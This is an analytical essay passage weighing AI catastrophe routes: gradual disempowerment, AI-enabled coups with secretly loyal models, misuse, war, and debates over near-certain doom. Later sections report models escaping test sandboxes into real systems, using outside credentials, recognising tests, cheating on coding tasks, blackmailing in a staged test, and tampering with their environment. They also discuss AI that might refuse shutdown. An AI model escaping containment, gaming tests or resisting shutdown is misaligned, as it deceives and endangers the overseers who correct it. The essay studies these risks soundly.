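*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that slow loss of control isn't really a separate danger. In its most convincing versions, either the AIs are misaligned or a small group of people gains all the power. If alignment works, the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant where things are heading, and it will tell them that they are about to lose control. They have strong reasons to prevent that, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay's guess is that a world in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as catastrophe through misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

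It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs could work on alignment while humans were slowly losing control. If those AIs were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI that seeks power.

In the discussion below the essay, Jan Kulveit replies that the outcome depends on what an AI is aligned to. A government's AI systems might be loyal to the state as an institution, in which case officials would gradually end up just signing what the systems put in front of them. Or the systems might be loyal to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Kulveit accepts that the problem would disappear if "aligned" meant that AI carried out the considered wishes of all humanity, but not if it meant only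 that AI does roughly what its developer wants.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a loyal AI would not solve this, because people are not the only agents. As an illustration, it supposes that individuals have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and that companies and states have 20% each. Suppose, to continue the example, that AI makes individuals three times as effective but makes companies and states ten times as effective, because they can afford more of it and use it better. The individuals' share then falls from 60% to about 31%, even though they all have loyal AIs. If AI helped all three groups equally, the individuals' share would stay at 60%.

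People may also not want to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case it can against its own position by describing a future in which customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Companies stop selling more honest assistants, partly because those assistants make the companies look bad. The few people who still want honest advice control less than 1% of the world's wealth. The essay calls this scenario more convincing than expected but still not very likely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

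*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality, push them into value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. Those ratings support the worry about flattery. The study doesn't treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, and it can't show whether companies and governments are drifting away from human interests. It does describe how AI's effects on individual users could contribute to such a drift. If teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone, and the AIs distort what the teams produce, more of the economy's important work will stop reflecting human values.

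### Owners and voters

People could lose their wages without losing their income because, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, somebody owns the AI companies. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, companies can make more AIs so cheaply that those wages may fall to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Very few people would hold the wealth, but they would still decide what the economy produced, including which films and ideas succeeded.

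Kulveit answers that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. People who live on dividends and tax-funded payments instead of wages depend even more on a state that no longer needs them. Income can also belong to someone in name only. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in how much these bodies collected and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no such power.

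A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gently. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew the fates of those two and of Louis XVI of France. If AI follows that pattern, some countries will lose power through force and the rest will surrender it to avoid force, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. Another reader added that medieval kings had been useful for settling disputes between nobles, and became easier to remove once they no longer served that purpose. This point fits Kulveit's theory better because it makes power depend on being needed.

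Kulveit doubts that rich consumers would stay in charge, because culture shapes what consumers want. His example is Elon Musk, whose opinions are sometimes influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. The essay's author replies that ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that an idea that left its followers unable to function would not spread for long. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that owners could keep their wealth for a long time while slowly changing their minds about what to use it for.

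None of this shows that ordinary people would keep control. At best, the argument from ownership shows that a small group would keep it, an outcome similar to a deliberate seizure of power. Whether to call that doom depends on whether decisions by a few thousand shareholders and officials count as "humanity" deciding its future.

### Taking control back

A slow process should leave time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them. It suggests leaving most of the work until then. It adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be wise, just as it is wise not to let a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

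The question is whether people could later change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this part of its definition. Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and also to have no realistic way of ever getting it back. The probability is therefore

P(permanent disempowerment) = P(influence lost) × P(no way back, if influence is lost)

If people have a 50% chance of losing their influence and an 80% chance of recovering it after a loss, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10%. Most accounts of gradual loss focus on whether people would lose influence, but whether they would recover it deserves just as much argument.

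*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one reason why the loss of control might be irreversible. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, which makes further delegation look more sensible. The argument is not supported by data, and it is weaker if AI can also teach people the lost skills.

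*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a similar trap for one person with an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment by comparing what the person could have achieved alone with what they can now expect to achieve, both judged by their original goals. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less and less with a plan that ignores its advice, even though their goals haven't changed. In the model, an externally imposed limit on the adviser's influence also limits this loss. The model can't be used to estimate how many people or governments will fall into the trap.

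In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also argue, organise and fight back. They respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects the path to losing control to branch or reverse, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology itself does.

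This makes a quiet slide less likely, but the outcome may still be unsafe because the upheaval could be violent. Christiano's 2019 account also included some resistance, from populist movements that demanded reform without knowing what to aim at and from countries that stopped and were overtaken. Resistance is most likely to work if the main AI powers slow down together, or if slowing down sets a country back less than Christiano assumed.

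### One person, two estimates

A person can give a low estimate for sudden takeover and a high one for permanent disempowerment. Suppose they give sudden takeover a 5% chance, and a 30% chance that humans slowly and permanently lose control if it never happens. Their total estimate for permanent disempowerment is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 33.5%, but they would say 5% if a reporter asked about an AI uprising.

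Suppose researchers solve alignment and this eliminates the risk of takeover. If Kulveit is right that gradual loss of control doesn't require misaligned AI, the total risk falls only to 30%. If nine-tenths of the gradual risk comes from misalignment, the total falls to 3%. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore differ by a factor of ten on how much risk would remain after alignment is solved.

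In 2023, Christiano put the probability of takeover at 22% and the probability of irreversible damage to humanity's future from all causes at 46%. One participant in the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a combined probability of around 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and about 10% to direct takeover. The 40% would be lower if it excluded outcomes in which some people stay in charge.

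Andrew Critch, who wrote *TASRA* with Russell, goes further and expects the slow route to kill people. In the discussion of his 2024 post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 44% chance to a path to extinction that falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He thought the most likely cause was the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. Few of the arguments above support such a high probability of extinction in particular. People might survive alongside an economy that has no use for them, and they would all die only if it took over or ruined nearly everything they live on.

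## Misuse, seizures of power and war as routes to catastrophe

People could cause a catastrophe, deliberately or recklessly, by using AI to commit mass murder, seize a country or fight a war. The AI may do exactly what its owners ask, so an estimate that covers only misaligned AI leaves out most of this risk.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four groups by cause. Malicious use is deliberate harm by terrorists, or by governments that use AI to crush dissent. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to release unsafe systems or let them make decisions, although none of the competitors wants the result. Organisational risks are accidents like those at Chernobyl and on the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company might, for instance, leak a dangerous model or silence employees who notice a problem. Rogue AI is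 the loss of control over systems more intelligent than their makers, the danger Yudkowsky and Soares write about.

One catastrophe can have several of these causes. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". The agent collected information about nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. A more capable version would have been a case of both malicious use and rogue AI.

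*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models which of the four causes would most likely be the primary one in extinction or a similar loss of power. Rogue AI received 88% of the answers, the AI race 10%, organisational failure 1% and malicious use almost none. These shares don't show how much risk the models would assign to misuse, because each model had to pick a single cause. A model that attributed 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the others would still have answered "rogue AI". Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written about the subject.

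### Who intends to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. The classes depend on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the first one that matches. An attack on one enemy that ends up killing nearly everybody counts as intentional, much as the law can treat a killer's accidental victims as murdered.

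They tell one story for each class:

| Who intends to kill | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become workers, friends and eventually voters. People lose their economic and political weight, machines replace farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. |
| States | Automated countries need one another less. They give drone fleets fixed rules for striking back, and small violations escalate into a world war that the machines keep fighting as people die. |
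| Institutions | Self-sufficient robotics companies come into armed conflict with governments. One company releases a disease, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, and the bargaining fails. |
| Individuals | People who want humanity to die rehearse an attack in realistic simulations until they have removed its weak points, then carry it out. |
| AI | An AI that has picked up a desire to survive by imitating people takes control with human allies. Once machines can run the economy alone, it uses living things, including people, as raw material. |

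Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't assign them probabilities. All the stories except the one about individuals depend on machines that can mine, manufacture or fight with very little human help. That would require an enormous expansion of robotics, which people would see coming.

Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team at RAND concluded none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The team did not examine the scenario in which an economy slowly takes over the land people need for food, so its conclusion may not apply there.

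The taxonomy leaves out both extinction through falling birth rates and any future in which people survive under a tyranny they can never remove.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Would-be rulers have always needed many helpers, including soldiers to occupy the capital, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running. Any of these people can refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

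AI that could do these jobs would remove that check. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If automation reduces the number of commanders to three, the chance rises to 51%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer who might refuse. If copies of a single AI held all twenty posts, the plotter might need to influence only one decision.

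An AI that obeys its owner perfectly makes this worse. Human soldiers may refuse orders because of their consciences, families in the crowd or doubts about who will win, but a perfectly obedient AI would follow every order and wouldn't leak the plan. It is also more useful to a plotter than an unreliable system, which might ignore an order at the decisive moment. Success at intent alignment could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a takeover by humans easier.

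Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly, and an army might then buy it without knowing. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anyone else's. The leaders of an AI company might have such access for a while if their models were rapidly improving themselves.

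One remedy is to build AI that refuses to help with misuse or seizures of power. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that AI systems with ethical characters of their own "quite reliably and robustly" refuse to serve vicious ends. The paper still considers such systems dangerous in a different way. An AI that can refuse a tyrant might also refuse a legitimate government that wants to switch it off. Training AI to obey lawful orders but never to help anyone seize power would leave people with more control. Someone would still have to check that nobody had secretly changed the training.

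The likelihood of such a coup depends largely on whether one group gets far ahead. If several companies and governments have similar systems, a plotter's AI will face other AIs that defend the existing order. Armies may also be slow to replace their soldiers with AI, for the same reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for other institutions. A sudden jump in capability inside one company would weaken both protections.

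### When tyranny counts as doom

A coup in one country, even a very powerful one, would usually be a disaster humanity could recover from. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but permanence would be very hard to achieve. The regime would have to control the whole world, or at least be safe from everyone outside it, and outlast every revolt, economic crisis and succession dispute.

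AI could help dictatorships stay in power. Past dictatorships needed many citizens to spy on the rest, while automated surveillance would need very few. Many regimes have fallen after the dictator died, but an AI that carried on the dictator's policies would not die of old age.

The probability of an existential catastrophe through a coup is therefore the product of the probabilities of each step. If there is a 10% chance that somebody uses AI to seize a major country, a 25% chance that they then go on to control the world, and a 40% chance that their control then becomes permanent, the probability is 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 1%. Someone with the same beliefs who counts any AI-enabled coup in a major country as doom would report 10%.

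The last of these factors is the hardest to estimate. Every past regime depended on human helpers, so the fact that none lasted forever is weaker evidence than it seems that a regime relying on AI would also end.

Even a prosperous and well-meaning world government could do great harm if it permanently fixed today's values. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral views that many people now reject, and that our own views probably contain errors we haven't noticed. Whether the harm would be drastic enough to count as existential depends on how bad those values are.

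A permanent ruler would also have the means to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that whoever controls a population can easily kill it by ordering one part to kill the other. Historical genocides needed little technology. But the Observatory was writing about an AI in control, and human rulers usually want subjects, or at least want their families and supporters to live. Coups therefore add much more to the chance of permanent disempowerment than to the chance of extinction.

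### Biological weapons

Some people want to kill everyone. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Groups like this have so far lacked the ability to kill everyone, but AI might give it to them.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. They assume that the chance of a terrible engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, so AI that enabled ten times as many people would make one ten times as likely. The risk could grow faster than that if the newcomers are more dangerous on average than trained biologists, who have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something strange. It could grow more slowly if companies restrict access to dangerous models and governments improve disease monitoring.

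Experts disagree about how much AI already helps people make biological weapons. Many safety assessments assume that amateurs would fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, partly by examining a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry, and conclude that existing models already increase the risk. If they are right, an attack has become more likely, but that is little evidence about whether it would kill everyone.

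Humanity would probably survive most attacks of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate bioterrorism with a story that ends in millions of deaths. Human attackers who wanted to cause extinction would face the obstacles RAND described, and they would depend on the society they were destroying for food and supplies. An AI that could continue the attack without them would not have this problem, but it would be very close to a rogue AI.

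### War at machine speed

AI could make wars more likely to start. A government that sends drones instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to voters. Countries may misjudge their chances of winning because they have never seen the new weapons in use. If an AI-assisted cyberattack conceals its origin, the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

A war could also escalate before anyone understood what was happening. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about defences that would launch a counterattack automatically. If both sides had them, one malfunction could set off a "flash war", like the stock market flash crash of 2010 but without the quick recovery.

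Military leaders might accept this danger even if they understood it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while not automating carries a 99% chance of defeat. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation could reasonably choose to automate. Their opponents face the same choice, so both sides may automate without either gaining an advantage. If each then has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

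RAND found that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Critch and Tsimerman's story about states is worse because the machines continue fighting after the people who sent them are dead. Ordinary wars end partly because armies run out of soldiers, supplies or the will to fight. A war fought by machines might lack these limits, but only if factories and mines could keep supplying the machines without human workers.

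Christiano's 9% estimate is for most humans dying without an AI takeover, so the probability of extinction from war and terrorism should be much lower. War could still increase the risk of extinction indirectly, because a country losing a war would be reluctant to spend time testing its AI.

### What 272 experts feared by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

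In one question, each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Experts chose these two risks about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random, but roughly three-quarters of them left each one out.

The experts also estimated how severe the harm would be, this time only for risks they knew well. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and power centralisation an 18% chance, if organisations and governments continued as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

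These estimates include harms far short of doom. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed a million people (about one in 8,000 worldwide), caused a loss of $100 billion (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), or severely damaged things like democracy. Power centralisation included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so experts who chose it may have been thinking of inequality as much as coups. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they also had different participants.

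Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. The results are better evidence that experts take misuse and concentrated power seriously than of how likely either is to end humanity.

### Adding up the routes

One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The total is about 10.6%, just inside the high band, and about three-quarters of it comes from routes that don't involve misalignment.

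The general rule for two routes, A and B, is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is zero if the routes exclude each other, as the reviewer's phrase "in other ways" suggests. The two figures should also cover the same outcome and period, but it is less clear that they do, because the 8% is for "the near future" and the 2.6% has no stated deadline.

If the two routes were independent instead, both could occur, and the total would be 1 − 0.974 × 0.92, or 10.4%. The difference is small here but grows with larger probabilities. Two independent routes at 40% each give 64%, while two that exclude each other give 80%.

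If someone uses AI to attempt a coup and the AI ends up in charge, the result could count as misuse, because a human started it, or as an AI takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anybody who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control.

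Either choice is fine, but the event must be counted only once. If two percentage points of the reviewer's 2.6%, and the same two points of the 8%, referred to failed coups of this kind, the total would be 2.6 + 8 − 2, or 8.6%, which is back in the low band. Critch and Tsimerman avoid the problem by putting each scenario in the first class that fits. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked researchers how plausible they found different routes, lists as a limitation that its scenarios may overlap.

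The Delphi results show why the probabilities of separate risks can't simply be added. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, which would add up to at least 180%. If these risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they nearly always occurred together, it could be close to the highest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

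Reducing one risk can increase another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make bioterrorism harder but a coup easier, and surveillance meant to catch terrorists could help a dictator stay in power. If AI became perfectly obedient to its owners, the reviewer's 2.6% might fall to zero. But if that obedience made coups easier and raised the 8% to 10.6%, the total risk would not change.

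## Is near-certainty justified?

Many people who fear an AI takeover think that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure of one. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a confidence that Kraus calls premature. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier writes that many researchers in the field expect AI to match or exceed human intelligence soon. She says many of them also think it could take over the world, but most have important disagreements with MIRI.

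An estimate above 90% requires reasons to think that the good behaviour of existing AI systems won't carry over to superintelligence, and that people will fail to correct the problem in time. If nobody knows whether the good behaviour will carry over, that is a reason to choose a number nearer the middle.

### Friendly because they are weak

In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney tried to break up Roose's marriage. Collier notes that by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and openly hostile behaviour of this kind had become extremely rare. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use AI every day in situations that weren't in its training, yet hardly anyone catches a system plotting to kill everybody. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer.

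They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, for much the same reason as Quintin Pope. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, replies that upbringing is much less reliable at preventing extramarital sex.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends the book in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepts that human designers have an advantage over evolution because they can check their work and plan ahead, but he says the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. He quotes an example from the book's supplement, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Caring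 about any of these would get the barn painted, but could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent system.

Harms also doubts that developers can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet. He imagines a person who uploads their mind to a computer and then edits it until they want only to work as an accountant. Practically none of a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, just as human desires evolved among ancestors who had never encountered condoms.

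Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that most merely look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm when they misbehave. S.K. argues that no known model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model that wanted power would gain nothing by trying to take it now.

### Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that should keep an AI away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. This suggests that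 developers can greatly reduce a fault once they have found it.

Over the same period, however, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It made the change in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the newer model.

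The rating depends heavily on whether tests can find hidden misalignment. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its other precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It also warns that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

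Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that look inside its models to see when this suspicion affects what they do. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

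These figures make it harder to rule out that some of the good behaviour is an act. Suppose a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. To fail only 3.1% of the time, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. If it instead misbehaved in a tenth of the tests it didn't recognise, it would still need to recognise about 69%. Both are well above the 43% in Anthropic's transcripts. Those transcripts came from different tests, and the tools may miss some cases, but the gap suggests that an act could explain only part of the good behaviour.

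### Incidents and opportunities

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened during hacking exercises. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

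Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little chance to do this kind of damage, so the four cases found among them don't show how often it happens when the model has the chance. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

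Optimists can fairly infer that training produces systems that mostly do what people intend, and that developers can sharply reduce known faults. This is evidence against the idea that a trained AI's goals are practically random. Pessimists can fairly infer that misbehaviour is rare partly because opportunities are rare, and that good test results are weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. The incidents Anthropic investigated began with exercises people had set, so they are weak evidence that the models had lasting power as a goal. Taken together, this evidence fits an estimate of 10% or 50% at least as well as one of 95%.

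### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Collier thinks they tacitly assume a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in ability. Having only one shot is much less frightening if earlier systems are similar enough to superintelligence to learn from. She complains that the book covers fast takeoff in just two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier still thinks that without such a jump, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

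Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that can kill everyone. Microsoft's power falls between these extremes, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see problems and fix them.

In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that people raise as slaves. However slowly the dragons grow, they will roast their owners once they are big enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that we know nothing about how to raise dragons safely, whereas companies have made language models much easier to control by releasing them and fixing the problems they observe.

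Yudkowsky is right that some system will be the first that could kill everyone, however gradually AI improves. The disagreement is about how much earlier systems can teach us about that one. Suppose safety methods have worked on each of *n* generations of AI, and we have no reason to think the next will be different. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives

P(the methods work next time) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

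After eight successes, this gives a 10% chance that the methods fail next time. Someone who puts failure above 90% needs a reason to disregard most of the record.

Pessimists argue that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability rises smoothly, because it might start to hide its aims or get its first real chance to act on them. S.K. points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which developers improve their AI step by step but miss the misalignment of one generation because they can't read its reasoning. By the time they find a problem, the next generation is working against them. This is a plausible way for gradual improvement to fail, but to be nearly certain of failure, one would have to be confident both that AI will conceal its aims and that researchers won't find out.

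The pace of progress still affects how many chances researchers get. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent years there. Progress may now be speeding up. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. At 1.9 times the old speed, ten years of research would take a little over five. Researchers would have less time, but still far more than the days or weeks in the fastest takeoff scenarios.

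### The warnings of 2026

Having more chances helps only if people notice smaller failures and respond. The incidents of 2026 were small warnings, and at least two organisations changed their practices in response. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* shows that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic encouraged other companies to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

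Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and published an account of three incidents. It later found a fourth, and has since notified everyone affected by the four.

The response also had serious weaknesses. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company missed it in its first search and didn't find it until August. Switching off internet access keeps a model contained during a test but doesn't change the model's goals. Anthropic also later released more capable models, in September and November.

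Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". The events of 2026 support the weaker claim that nobody yet knows whether AI companies would stop for years, at enormous cost, after a worse incident. Anthropic responded quickly that year, but the remedy was fairly cheap.

The book's story of a takeover assumes much less caution than this. It begins with an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus objected in 2025 that people would surely be more careful by the time such a system existed. By November 2026, AI was solving open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then Anthropic was testing its models extensively, and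 Europe had a law on AI. This suggests that people may get more warning than Sable's makers did, though it doesn't refute the book, because the story was only an illustration.

### Can the theory be tested?

Barnett and colleagues make the more basic complaint that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts what superintelligent AI will do but nothing about earlier systems. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating evidence unevenly. The book's supplement cites misbehaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in a staged test and cheating on programming tasks, as support for the theory. But when models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares call the models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies have trained them to seem friendly.

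Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. It could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect because we know a great deal about what people who bring cookies usually want and much less about what goes on inside an AI.

Collier has a similar worry. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and concluded that it would end up with alien values. The book argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it instead of writing it. If opposite premises lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion may not depend much on either premise. Yudkowsky's older argument was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself, and Collier thinks the book should have defended that argument openly.

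The two sides disagree about what the known misbehaviour shows. Barnett and colleagues think it looks human, because flattery, cheating and antisemitism all have plenty of human precedents. S.K. replies that some chatbots' fascination with spirals is hard to explain in human terms, and that human drives wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because humans have committed genocide. That is a fair warning about takeover, but an AI with broadly human drives would probably care at least a little whether people survived, which would weaken the argument that it would kill everyone.

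Harms does say what pessimists should expect to see before superintelligence. He expects models to make small attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and thinks these have already begun. For example, the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana, tampered with its environment to get more time for its work. He doesn't expect training to reward thoughts of world domination, since a model can't act on them during training. He predicts that the first real thoughts of takeover will sound well-meaning, such as a plan to reach more people to help them. Researchers who can read a model's reasoning could check that prediction.

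Evidence can also change an estimate without refuting the theory behind it. Someone who is 95% sure of doom gives it odds of 19 to 1. Suppose they decide that existing models were twice as likely to behave well if alignment methods will carry over to superintelligence as they were if those methods won't. If doom depends only on whether those methods carry over, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. If good behaviour was five times as likely, the odds fall to 3.8 to 1, or 79%.

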